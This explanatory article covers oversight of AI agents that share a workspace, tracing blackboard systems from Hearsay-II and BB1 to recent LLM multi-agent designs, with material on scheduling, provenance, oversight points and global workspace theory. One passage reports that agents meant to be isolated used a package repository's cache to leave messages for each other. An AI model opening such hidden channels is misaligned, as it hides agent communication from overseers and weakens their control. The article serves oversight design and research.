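# Overseeing AI agents that share a workspace

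## What is a shared workspace, and what is there to oversee in one?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop: the model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a payment system, reads the result, and continues until it signals that the task is finished. Many systems now combine several models, for example one that searches, one that writes and one that checks. The models share much of their information through a store that all of them can open, such as a notes file, a message board or a code repository. To oversee such a system, people must be able to see what the models are doing as a group, stop them when something goes wrong, and work out afterwards how they produced the result. Checking the models one at a time is not enough, because what each model does depends on text the others have written.

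### A purchase that goes wrong

A company might let an AI system buy its spare parts. Four model instances share the work. A searcher finds prices, an analyst decides how many units to buy, a checker reviews the decision, and an executor places the order. Each is a component, meaning one model instance with its own prompt (its standing instructions) and its own context (the text it reads to produce its next output). All four may run on the same model, but they count as separate components because their prompts and contexts differ. Most papers call a component an agent.

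The scaffold is the ordinary software around the components. It runs them, gives them tools and passes text between them. The scheduler decides which component acts next, and it can be a few lines of code or another language model. All four components can read and write one file, which is their shared workspace. Each item in the file is called an entry.

One day the system buys a part that costs 90 dollars:

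1. The searcher misreads the supplier's page and writes an entry giving the price as 9 dollars.
2. The analyst reads the entry and recommends buying 1,000 units.
3. The checker reads the price and the recommendation, and approves.
4. The executor places the order, on terms that allow no cancellation.

The company expected to pay $9,000 but owes $90,000. Even so, three of the four components did roughly what a sensible employee might have done with the same file. The analyst's recommendation made sense for a $9 part. If the checker was instructed to confirm that the recommendation followed from the recorded price, it did so.

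An investigator will probably start with the traces. A trace is the record of one component's inputs, reasoning and actions. The reasoning is usually the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. The executor's trace shows an approved order, correctly placed. The analyst's trace shows the figure 9 as an input and a recommendation as the output, but not the supplier's page. A monitor (a person, program or model that examines activity and can raise an alarm or stop it) could read either trace in full and find no mistake. Attribution means finding which component caused an outcome, and at which step. Here it requires following the figure back through the file to the searcher.

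The figure travelled by a simple mechanism. A language model has no standing view of a file; the scaffold has to copy text into its context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this, which in simpler notation is

$$C_i = R(P_i, q_i) \cup R(S, q_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the context of component $i$, $P_i$ is its private store, $S$ is the shared store, $q_i$ is what the component is looking for, and $R$ is the retrieval procedure that finds matching items. The context combines the results from both stores. When the analyst looks for the price of the part, it therefore gets the searcher's entry alongside its own notes, even though neither component addressed the other. The scaffold joins the two sets of results into a single run of text, and unless it adds labels, the model may be unable to tell its own notes from entries written by others.

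Systems differ in how much they retrieve. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system at one extreme, where every selected component receives the whole public store as its prompt and has no separate memory module. A wrong price in that store reaches every component that acts afterward, whereas with selective retrieval it reaches only the components whose queries match it.

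### Stores built for cooperation, and stores that become useful for it

Engineers have built stores for this purpose since the 1970s, when the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II became the first blackboard system. In a blackboard system, specialist programs cooperate only by reading and changing a shared, structured store. In *Blackboard Systems*, a 1991 introduction for programmers, Corkill compared them to human experts sitting around a blackboard, each adding a contribution when the work so far allows it. Corkill did not count programs that merely communicate through a common database, because a true blackboard system, in his view, has closely interacting specialists and a separate mechanism for controlling them.

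"Shared workspace" is a much looser term. It covers any store that several components can both read and write, whether or not anybody meant it for communication.

Many current stores were designed for agents to share. In the agent teams that Anthropic offers in its coding tool Claude Code, agents share a task list, claim work from it and message each other. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, an experiment in which 27 agents pursue set goals for eight hours a day using memory files, a group chat, email and Google Docs. Other stores were originally made for people. According to Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, agents at the company build their understanding from any text a team makes searchable, including Slack channels, code, documents and meeting notes. These records become a shared workspace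 once several agents can write to them as well as read them.

Components can also start using a store this way without anyone planning it. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a week in which the consultancy Thoughtworks had ten engineers use coding agents to build the kind of system an airline uses to rearrange flights and crews when something goes wrong. The engineers had told the agents to write plans tied to the numbered sections of a common specification, and to save those plans in the code repository they all shared. Builds kept failing, so the engineers added a rule that agents should commit changes continually and keep merging in everyone else's. Each merge then brought in the other agents' plans along with their code. One agent was writing a search for recovery options, and another was writing the evaluator the search would need to call. When either marked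 a line of its plan as in progress, the other saw the mark and left that line alone, and it found notes on how the finished work functioned once the line was done.

Edwards-Alexander calls this emergent behavior. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, for group behavior that no component was instructed to produce and that testing each component alone does not reveal. The coordination in Barcelona seems to fit, at least until the engineers noticed it and began directing agents to watch each other's progress. The mistaken purchase does not fit, since a test of the searcher alone could have caught the misreading. The Barcelona story is one practitioner's account of one week, with no comparison group, and Edwards-Alexander doubts that the team could reliably reproduce the effect. The constant commits later overloaded the build servers, so the team went back to pushing larger, less frequent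 changes, and the agents lost their steady supply of news about each other. A rule about build failures had opened a communication channel and a concern about server load mostly closed it, though neither decision was about communication.

Agents can share a workspace even when the system's designers meant to isolate them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used the cache of a package repository to leave messages for each other (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). An overseer therefore can't identify all the shared workspaces in a system by relying on which stores the designers labelled as shared. In practice, anything that one component can change and another can later observe is a shared workspace.

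### Why builders choose a shared store

One reason to use a common store is that it can reduce the number of links between components. If each of $n$ components may need to exchange information with every other, connecting them directly takes up to $n(n-1)/2$ links, because each has $n-1$ possible partners and each pair shares one link. With a common store, each component needs only a link to the store, for a total of $n$. For the four purchasing components the saving is trivial, since they need four links instead of six. The AI Village also began with four agents. It now has 27, which would need 351 direct links or 27 links to a store, and a twenty-eighth agent would add 27 direct links or one link to a store.

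Agents can also keep the number of links down without a shared store if they all report to one main agent. The subagents in Anthropic's coding tool work this way, and they need only $n-1$ links. But everything then has to pass through the main agent's context, and the subagents may never learn what it leaves out of its instructions.

A shared workspace can reduce the number of links between components without reducing how much they read. If each of $n$ components writes one entry per round and reads every entry, the scaffold delivers $n^2$ entries per round, however the components are connected. Han and Zhang dealt with this partly by including a "cleaner", a component that deletes useless or redundant messages. Their system used the second-fewest tokens (the units of text by which model use is metered) of the multi-component systems they compared on a mathematics benchmark.

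Builders also had reasons other than wiring to use a shared workspace. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that early systems gave each component its own memory and had them exchange messages, which led to duplicated work, fragmented context and heavy communication overhead as teams and tasks grew. Shared stores eased these problems but brought new ones: clutter, components competing to write, and a lack of access rules that account for who is asking. Modularity is an older reason. Corkill pointed out that a developer can add, improve or remove a specialist in a blackboard system without changing the rest.

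Improved accuracy is a weaker reason to use a shared workspace. Across six benchmarks, Han and Zhang's system averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.6% for the best rival multi-component system and 80.1% for a single model, Qwen 2.5, reasoning step by step. On the harder of the two mathematics benchmarks, the single model beat the system by 76.4% to 72.8%, apparently because the system randomly assigned its roles to Qwen and a model that was weaker at mathematics. With Qwen in every role, the system scored 78.6%. These are 2024 models and the numbers would be different today, but they give no reason to think that a shared store alone makes a group much more accurate.

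### What the store costs an overseer

The properties that make a shared store convenient for programmers had names by 1985, when Gelernter's *Generative Communication in Linda* described a programming language whose processes communicate by placing labelled bundles of data, called tuples, in a common space. One operation adds a tuple, a second reads it and leaves it in place, and a third withdraws it. Gelernter observed that in most languages of the time, a sender had to name its receiver. In Linda, sender and receiver have no prior knowledge of each other, and the process that adds a tuple may finish before the process that collects it has started. Carriero and Gelernter (1989), in *Linda in Context*, added that the lifetime of the space "isn't bounded by the programs it encompasses", so it can carry information from past programs to future ones.

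For an overseer these are two separate problems. The first is that the reader of an entry may not know who wrote it. The analyst finds "unit price: 9 dollars" in the file. The figure might come from the supplier, a human buyer, or a guess, and the entry looks the same in each case. Blackboard designers intended this. Corkill wrote that a specialist does not need to know the expertise "or even the existence" of the others. The writer may also not know how an entry will be used. The searcher's prompt may have asked for a rough price without mentioning that an irrevocable order would depend on the answer. A scaffold can reduce the problem by recording an entry's provenance (who wrote it, when, and from which earlier entries), but somebody has to build that in.

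The second drawback is that entries outlast the components that wrote them. By the time the analyst starts, the scaffold may have shut the searcher down. Nobody can ask it where the 9 came from, and a fresh copy of the same model would have the same abilities but none of the context. Shutting down a faulty component also leaves its entries in place, so the wrong price will still be there next month when a different component looks up what the company paid last time. Corkill counted this persistence as a strength, because a contribution that seems irrelevant at first can matter much later, once other work has supplied the context. But a mistake that seems irrelevant at first can also matter later, for the same reason.

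Entries can also disappear too soon. Linda's withdrawing operation removes a tuple as it delivers it, and Han and Zhang's cleaner deletes messages outright. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists ways to settle conflicting writes, the simplest of which is to let the last write win. Under that rule, if someone corrects the price to 90 dollars after the order has gone out, the file will show a 90-dollar part and an approved order for 1,000 of them, with no record of the earlier price that led to the order. Keeping every version avoids this. Another method on the list averages the conflicting values, weighted by each writer's confidence. If two equally confident searchers reported 9 and 90 dollars, the result would be 49.50 dollars, a price that no supplier quoted.

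However, a shared store can also make monitoring easier. Direct messages among the four purchasing components could run along six separate channels, and a monitor would have to tap every one. A shared store puts the traffic in one place, provided that the components have no other way to communicate. *Beyond Text-Passing* argues that exchanging free text between agents makes systems hard to audit, and proposes that agents coordinate instead through explicit shared structures, including a graph that records what depends on what. That argument supports a carefully structured store with recorded dependencies, not a notes file like the purchasing team's.

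### Six places to look

An oversight point is a place in the system where a monitor can observe, check or stop activity. Some research software already keeps several of these places apart. In Terrarium, the testbed presented in *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies*, posting a message to the blackboard, retrieving information and acting on the environment are distinct operations. On its way from the supplier's page to the final order, the wrong price passes six such points:

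- A component's reasoning: the searcher's chain of thought as it reads the supplier's page and settles on 9 dollars.
- The write: the searcher's attempt to add the price entry, before the file accepts it.
- The stored contents: the price, the recommendation and the approval, as they sit together in the file.
- The scheduler: the decision to run the executor next, now that an approval has appeared.
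- The read: the retrieval that copies the price entry into the analyst's context, and later into the checker's.
- The action on the outside world: the order for 1,000 units, before it reaches the supplier.

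## How do blackboard systems decide which component acts next?

A blackboard system has no set order of work, unlike the purchasing components, which naturally searched, decided, checked and then ordered. One new entry can give several components something to do, and whichever acts first changes the store and therefore what the others can usefully do next. A scheduler selects which component acts next, and builders of blackboard systems call making this choice the control problem. The choice matters to an overseer because it determines which entries other components build on and which checks never run.

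Blackboard systems usually let entries in freely, unlike global workspace models, in which entries compete for a limited workspace. But blackboard systems have to ration the work done on entries, because the possible work grows much faster than the number of entries.

### How Hearsay-II chose

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes the version that ran at Carnegie-Mellon University in 1976. Speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four candidate phrases. In Hearsay-II's grammar, an average of 17 words could follow any given word, so even with the first word known, a six-word question had roughly $17^5$, or 1.4 million, possible continuations,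 too many for the system to follow up every one.

The system's components were about a dozen programs, which its builders called knowledge sources. The entries on the blackboard were hypotheses about what the speaker had said, and each belonged to a level: sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences or phrases. Each hypothesis had a label such as "Feldman", start and end times in the recording, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. It also had links to the hypotheses it was based on, an early form of provenance.

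Every knowledge source had a condition and an action. The condition described the situations in which the program could contribute, and the action made the contribution. One program's condition was the arrival of a new syllable, for example, and its action was to propose words containing that syllable. The system then worked in a cycle:

1. A knowledge source changes the blackboard, say by adding a syllable.
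2. A bookkeeping program looks up which knowledge sources have registered an interest in that kind of change. It puts their condition programs on the agenda, the list of work waiting to run.
3. When a condition program runs and finds the situation it needs, it puts its action on the agenda. It attaches the hypotheses that triggered the action and a short description of the changes the action will probably make.
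4. The scheduler calculates a priority for everything on the agenda and runs the item with the highest.

The descriptions attached in step 3 let the scheduler estimate an action's value without running it or having built-in knowledge of the individual programs. The estimate depended on the credibility and length of the hypotheses involved, and on how good the best existing hypotheses were for the same stretch of speech. The scheduler also lowered its confidence in a leading hypothesis if no larger hypothesis soon incorporated it.

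Erman and colleagues describe how the system processed a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" in 39 steps. The low-level programs proposed 90 words, of which four were right. From these words the system built a few starting points, including "are" at the beginning of the recording (rated 97) and "and Feldman" at the end (90). When it tried to extend "are", the grammar allowed 292 next words, and the system ruled out 277 of them based on the sound. The highest-rated of the remaining 15 was the surname "Reddy" (85). The right word, "any", was rated only 65.

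Hearsay-II's scheduler was conservative. It tried other phrases that looked almost as good as the best one, "are Reddy", which now had a rating of 91, instead of always extending the best phrase. It found "Feigenbaum" at the end of the recording and gave it a higher priority than "Reddy" because it was much longer, although its rating was lower, at 80. Working backwards from there, the system reached "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman", found that "any" was also the last word of "are any", and joined the two. It then took eleven more steps to try rival phrases, including "are Reddy cited by", before it accepted the right sentence. In all, the system worked on phrases that began with "are Reddy" in eight of its 39 steps.

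### Did the choosing help?

The scheduler made Hearsay-II both faster and more accurate. In one experiment by its builders, a version that ran every triggered action in turn had an error rate of 48%. The version whose scheduler ranked the actions had an error rate of 29% and took less than half the processing time. In another experiment, starting from credible word sequences anywhere in the sentence gave an error rate of 33%, against 53% for working from left to right from a single first word. The experiments used different vocabularies and versions of the system, so the error rates are comparable only within each experiment.

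By the end of 1976, Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of a small final test set, or two of 23 sentences from one speaker.

However, the scheduler's priorities were only as reliable as the ratings they were based on. In an earlier version, the scheduler chose freely at every level, including sounds and syllables, and Erman and colleagues found this "ineffective and harmful". Even for words, the right one ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 wrong competitors, and the programs that worked upward from the sound never proposed about a quarter of the words spoken. The builders therefore made the system process sounds, syllables and words in a fixed order, and let the scheduler choose only once it had sequences of several words. Ratings of these sequences were more reliable because neighboring words had to fit together in both grammar and sound.

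HARPY, another system from the same university, did better without this kind of scheduler. Its builders compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes. A fairly simple program then processed the recording from left to right, keeping every path whose score was close to the best. On the same test data, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences and used about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to more tuning and better rules for word boundaries. They also noted that HARPY's search took so little computation that it could keep weak-looking partial answers for longer, whereas Hearsay-II had to choose early and sometimes discarded the right path. Selecting what to work on saves effort but adds a kind of error that a fuller search avoids. Erman and colleagues expected HARPY's approach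 to become difficult once a task needed more complicated kinds of knowledge.

### How one confident mistake attracts work

A scheduler that ranks work by credibility will put a mistake first if the mistake has a high enough rating. Suppose the purchasing team worked from an agenda, and its file held two prices for the part: the searcher's 9 dollars, with a rating of 0.9, and 90 dollars from an old invoice, with a rating of 0.6. (All the ratings here are invented, and the formula is much simpler than Hearsay-II's.) Let the priority of an action be

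$$p = r \times g$$

where $r$ is the rating of the entry that triggered the action and $g$ is the designer's estimate of how far the action moves the task forward. The designer sets $g$ at 50 for recommending a quantity, 70 for reviewing a recommendation and 100 for placing an approved order. Going back to the supplier's page when two prices disagree gets 40. A disagreement is only as credible as its weaker side, so the recheck has $r = 0.6$. Every new entry inherits the rating of the entry it came from. The priorities then run as follows, with the winner of each cycle in bold:

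| Waiting action | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a quantity at 9 dollars | **45** | done | done |
| Review that recommendation | not yet possible | **63** | done |
| Place that order | not yet possible | not yet possible | **90** |
| Recommend a quantity at 90 dollars | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recheck the supplier's page | 24 | 24 | 24 |

After three cycles, the order has gone out. The file contained the right price all along, as well as the action that would have exposed the wrong one, but neither reached the top of the list.

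The recheck also gets harder to schedule as the work goes on. It would have needed a $g$ above 75 to win cycle 1, above 105 to win cycle 2, and above 150 to win cycle 3. Nobody had learned anything new about the price, but the threshold rose because the formula favors work that is closer to completion, and the mistaken line of work was getting closer. A designer could avoid this by making the recheck compulsory before any irrevocable order, so that it doesn't depend on the ranking.

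Hearsay-II marked down a leading hypothesis that went unused, but that would not help here because the analyst used the wrong price immediately. Hearsay-II also gave a hypothesis more credibility if it belonged to a cluster of hypotheses that supported each other, which could make matters worse here. That makes sense for speech because each word also has to match its own part of the recording, which is why "are Reddy" could take up eight steps and still lose. The recommendation to buy 1,000 units has no such evidence of its own, since it came entirely from the 9-dollar entry. If the scaffold counted the recommendation as support and raised the price's rating to 0.95, it would be counting one misreading twice.

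### Distraction between blackboards

A wrong entry can also come from a different machine. After helping build Hearsay-II, Victor Lesser worked on groups of processors that each had access to only part of a problem and exchanged partial results over a limited connection. With Daniel Corkill and others at the University of Massachusetts, he built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulated network for tracking vehicles by their sound. Each node was a blackboard system with its own scheduler and sent partial tracks to its neighbors.

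When a node receives a wrong partial result with a high rating, its scheduler may put extending that result ahead of the node's own better work. The group called this "distraction." As in the purchasing example, if a node's own best track has a rating of 0.7 and a neighbor with a faulty sensor sends one rated 0.9, work on the neighbor's track goes first when the expected gains are equal. The receiving node may be working correctly, so testing it alone would reveal no fault in its scheduler.

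A correct partial result from a neighbor can save a node a great deal of searching, so the node can't protect itself by ignoring its neighbors. It could discount outside ratings, but the right discount depends on the neighbor's reliability, which the rating sent with the track doesn't indicate. A 25% discount would lower the faulty 0.9 rating to 0.675, just below the node's own 0.7, but it would lower a correct 0.9 by the same amount.

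### BB1 and the plan on the blackboard

In Hearsay-II, the policy for choosing the next action was spread across different parts of the system. Some of it was in dedicated knowledge sources, such as one that controlled how many word hypotheses the others created. Other parts were numerical settings that the builders had tuned by watching training runs. A researcher could therefore see that one action had outranked another and still have trouble saying what strategy the system was following.

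Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1 (1985) put the strategy on a blackboard too. *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective* (Nii, 1986) distinguishes application systems, which combine the blackboard machinery with knowledge of one problem, from skeletal systems. BB1 is a skeletal system because it supplied the control machinery and builders added the knowledge for their own problem.

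A BB1 system has two blackboards. Ordinary knowledge sources work on the problem on the domain blackboard. Control knowledge sources write a plan on the control blackboard, with broad strategies at the top and, below them, narrower goals that each favor some type of action. A simple scheduler rates every action on the agenda against the current plan, picks the one with the highest rating, and carries it out. Control actions go through the same agenda, so the system can revise its strategy in the middle of a job.

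*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) gives an example from PROTEAN, a program that works out the three-dimensional shape of proteins. At cycle 27, the plan favored two kinds of action: positioning long helices (coiled stretches of the protein) relative to a reference helix, and fitting helices against each other. The highest-rated action, at 196, was to fit helix 3 against helix 2, but it could not run because the program had not yet positioned helix 3. The scheduler instead chose the highest-rated action that could run, which was to position helix 2, rated 92.

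The blocked action's high rating triggered a control knowledge source designed to unblock such actions. This source added the goal of positioning helix 3 to the plan. Around the same time, another control knowledge source added a goal to narrow down the possible locations for helix 2 because there were so many. At cycle 30 the scheduler rated the agenda against all five active goals and chose the action that positioned helix 3. BB1 retired that goal, narrowed down the locations for helix 2, and at cycle 34 ran the action that had been waiting since cycle 27.

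Someone who wondered why the program turned to helix 3 at cycle 30 could see on the control blackboard that it was pursuing a goal, which had been created because a particular action was blocked. This record is better evidence than an explanation composed afterwards, because the scheduler calculated its ratings from the plan recorded there. A person could also change a goal and see the ratings change. Johnson and Hayes-Roth say that BB1's abilities to explain its actions and to learn from them both depend critically on this design.

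Corkill, Lesser and Eva Hudlická had developed a scheduling system for vehicle tracking that worked backward from a goal whenever it could generate one, and otherwise reacted to whatever data had arrived. BB1 could weigh goals and new data against each other in a single rating. Hearsay-II had mixed similar methods, but its builders had designed each one specifically for speech.

If the purchasing team had run on BB1, its control blackboard might have shown a goal such as "finish orders quickly" and a low rating for the recheck. The investigator would then understand the choice but would still have to work out that it was wrong, because being able to read a plan isn't enough to tell whether it is a bad one.

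In *Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (1984), Hudlická and Lesser tried to automate the diagnosis of faults in a vehicle-tracking system. They gave a separate program a model of how the system was meant to behave, including which events should lead to which results. When an expected result failed to appear, the program worked backward through the model to find where the actual run had departed from it. The cause might be broken equipment, such as a sensor, or a badly chosen setting that had kept necessary work too low on the agenda.

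For the purchase, such a model might include the rule that if two prices disagree, the system should recheck them before placing any order. The recheck is missing from the run. The diagnosing program would look for the condition that should have triggered the recheck, find that it did, and find the recheck still on the agenda at 24. The fault must then lie in the priorities, not in the components. To reach this conclusion, the program needs a written account of the intended behavior and a record of the actions that the scheduler passed over.

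### A language model as the scheduler

The blackboard system by Han and Zhang replaces the agenda with a language model. They call this model the control unit. Their formula for it, slightly simplified, is

$$\{E_1, \dots, E_j\} = \mathrm{ConU}(q, B, \{D_1, \dots, D_n\})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $B$ is everything currently in the public store, and each $D$ is a short description of what one agent is good at. The result is the set of agents, $E_1$ to $E_j$, that act in the next round. The candidates include experts generated for the question and five standing roles: a planner, a critic, the cleaner that deletes entries, a conflict-resolver and a decider. The conflict-resolver identifies agents whose messages contradict each other, and those agents can then discuss the contradiction in a private part of the store. The decider ends the run when it judges that the store contains enough for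 an answer. If the decider hasn't ended the run after four rounds, all the agents give an answer and the system takes the one most similar to the rest.

Han and Zhang tested the control unit by removing it and telling each agent to decide for itself whether to respond. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 85.2% to 85.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.0% to 53.5% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and from 72.6% to 72.8% on the MATH benchmark. But the system used 3.7 times as many tokens on MMLU, 4.5 times as many on GPQA and 2.9 times as many on MATH. Good scheduling prevented mistakes in Hearsay-II, but here it mainly reduced token use. One likely reason is that a modern model can often answer such questions alone, so it matters less which agents respond.

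The full system used far fewer tokens than some rival designs. On MATH it used 4.7 million, while MaAS, which searches for a good arrangement of agents before running it, used 13.0 million and scored slightly lower, at 70.8%. MultiPersona, a fixed debate among agents, used only 2.2 million but scored 65.8%.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system in which no scheduler chooses the helpers. The system answers questions from a large collection of files when nobody has said which files matter. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance, except for one that searches the web. When the main agent working on the question needs something, it posts a request on the blackboard without addressing it to anyone, and each helper judges whether it can contribute. In one example, the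 main agent asked for data with certain likely column names, and three of eight helpers replied, together covering every file the question needed.

The researchers compared this with two close alternatives. In one, a retrieval program picked the five files that best matched the question. In the other, the main agent had the same helpers but assigned tasks to them by name. The scores are averages over three data science benchmarks, in percent:

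| Model | Retrieval | Assigned helpers | Volunteering helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

Volunteering scored higher than assignment with all four models, which are now more than a year old. It helped most where the main agent couldn't know what each helper had. On the astronomy questions, with 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8.5% to 18.0%. But assignment was better at finding the right files for the legal and wildfire questions. It had F1 scores, which combine how many of the right files a system finds with how many of the files it picks are right, of 0.45 and 0.58, compared with 0.30 and 0.50 for volunteering.

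The volunteering system also cost 1.8 times as much per question as the one with assigned helpers, in a sample of 50 questions. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having more models look at each request, rather than from better judgment about which ones should. Salemi and colleagues did not report a version of the assigned system with the same budget. The extra cost is consistent with what Han and Zhang found when they removed their control unit. If every agent has to read a request to decide whether to answer it, that reading adds to the cost.

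### What the new systems keep and what they drop

Both 2025 systems keep the shared store and the idea that its current contents should determine which component acts. Salemi and colleagues' system also keeps something close to the old condition part, since each helper judges whether it is suited to respond. Neither system has an agenda that lists every possible action with a rating.

| System | What makes the choice | What the choice leaves on record |
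|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | A formula applied to ratings | Waiting actions and their priorities |
| BB1 | Ratings against a written plan | The same, plus the plan and the reasons for its goals |
| Han and Zhang | A language model that reads the whole store | The names of the selected agents |
| Salemi and colleagues | Each helper, for itself | The request and the replies of those that answered |

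The two newer designs differ sharply in how exposed they are to distraction. In Han and Zhang's system, a confident wrong message reaches both the control unit and the agents it selects. The critic and the conflict-resolver are meant to catch it, but they act only if the control unit selects them. Salemi and colleagues had the helpers write their replies to a separate board that only the main agent can read, to keep the helpers from influencing each other. One helper's mistake can still mislead the main agent, but it cannot directly mislead the other helpers.

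That protection also prevents the helpers from building on each other's findings, which was the original purpose of a blackboard. Corkill's definition requires closely interacting specialists, so this system barely counts as a blackboard system. It is closer to a notice board where one agent advertises for help. Agents in Claude Code's agent teams similarly volunteer for work by claiming it from a shared task list.

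tianpan.co's *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026) argues for the older kind of sharing. When two agents post incompatible findings to a shared store, the conflict is in plain view, and a scheduler or a person can settle it. If each agent keeps its finding in its own context, the conflict may come to light only when somebody tries to combine their work. That is a real advantage, but being visible is not enough. In the invented purchasing run both prices sat in the file for three cycles, and the action that would have compared them kept losing.

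### When the reasons go unrecorded

Suppose the purchasing team's scheduler is a language model, and the file contains both prices, the recommendation and the approval. The model reads the whole file and returns the word "executor". An investigator later asks why no agent rechecked the supplier's page. If the scheduler had used an agenda, the investigator could see that the recheck had a priority of 24 and the order had 90. With the language model, the scaffold may have kept only the name of the chosen component. The investigator then couldn't tell whether the recheck was a close second or the model never considered it, and these problems need different fixes.

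When helpers volunteer, the gap is different because a helper that decides it has nothing to offer writes nothing on the board. If the only helper with the right file stays silent, the board looks the same as it would if the file didn't exist.

Rerunning the scheduler doesn't settle the question either. Hearsay-II calculated its priorities, so a researcher could change one rating and repeat the calculation. Han and Zhang ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output, so the control unit could select a different agent next time even if the store hadn't changed. An investigator could repeat the choice many times and count how often each agent is selected, but would need the exact text the control unit read, and the cleaner may have deleted part of it since.

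The deletion at least is easy to avoid. The scaffold could save a full copy of the store before every round, somewhere the models never see, without changing the models' prompts. There is some reason to keep clutter out of those prompts. When Han and Zhang had the cleaner mark redundant messages instead of deleting them, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on MMLU, 0.5 on GPQA and 1.6 on MATH.

When the control unit is a language model, the wording of an entry can also affect which component acts next. Hearsay-II's scheduler worked with ratings, times and levels, so the wording of a hypothesis had no effect on its priority. With a language model, an entry that ends with "price confirmed, ready to order" may move the executor up the list even if nobody confirmed the price. An overseer who wants to know what influenced the choice therefore has to consider the phrasing of every entry as well as its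 content. Checking writes against a fixed schema can reduce the influence of phrasing.

A builder could restore much of the older systems' scheduling method and still use the model's judgment. The scaffold could require the model to list every action it considers possible, rate each one and name the entries behind each rating. Ordinary code would then run the action with the highest rating and store the whole list. As in BB1, the stored ratings would actually determine the choice, although the model's stated reasons for them might not be the real ones. The ratings could also be poor, as Hearsay-II's were for single words. But over many runs a builder could compare them with how the actions turned out and calibrate them, which isn't possible when a scheduler returns only a name. The makers of HWIM, another speech system of the 1970s, calibrated each component's ratings against its performance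 on test data.

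## What do global workspace models say about access and broadcast?

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars drew on blackboard systems for global workspace theory, which tries to explain why people are aware of so little of what their brains process. Baars kept the many specialists and the shared store, but in his theory the store is tiny. Specialists compete to get information into it, and the winning information is broadcast, meaning it becomes available to all of them at once. Engineers have since copied this design into neural networks and AI agents, where it affects how much a monitor can see.

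### Competition and broadcast in the brain

In Baars's account, specialist processes for things like vision, language and movement work in parallel, mostly without awareness. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates how information competes for access to the workspace, using a well-known experiment in which people counting one basketball team's passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Counting gives priority to information about the passes. Information about the gorilla may not enter the workspace, so it never reaches the processes responsible for memory, speech and action.

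*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) proposes an agent architecture based on global workspace theory. It contrasts the workspace's broadcasts with blackboards, where agents have to keep checking the store to find out what to do next. That is true of a notes file but less true of Hearsay-II, whose bookkeeping program alerted the relevant specialists after every change. A clearer difference is that Hearsay-II let in any number of hypotheses and alerted only the relevant specialists, whereas a global workspace lets in very little and sends it to everyone.

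Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later proposed how the brain might do this. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal cortex and a few other regions. The network amplifies one piece of information and shares it across the brain. About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, activity jumps to a sustained state in many regions. They call this jump ignition. A weaker stimulus causes a local wave of activity that soon dies out.

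### The 2025 test

The Cogitate Consortium tested this neural version against integrated information theory (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as a failure, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

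The researchers showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, from three angles and for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The workspace theory made three main predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
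|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity reveals what a person is seeing | It separated faces from objects about 70% of the time (chance is 50%), but did not reveal which face or object it was, and barely revealed the angle |
| Prefrontal activity surges when an image appears and again when it disappears | It surged when the image appeared, but in the planned analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both surges |
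| The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronizes with the visual areas that handle that kind of image | The planned measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did |

The missing second surge is the most serious problem for the workspace theory. The electrodes picked up such surges in visual areas, so the method could detect them. Integrated information theory also failed seriously, because the sustained synchronization it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear. Ferrante and colleagues declined to declare a winner. Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing both theories in monkeys and mice.

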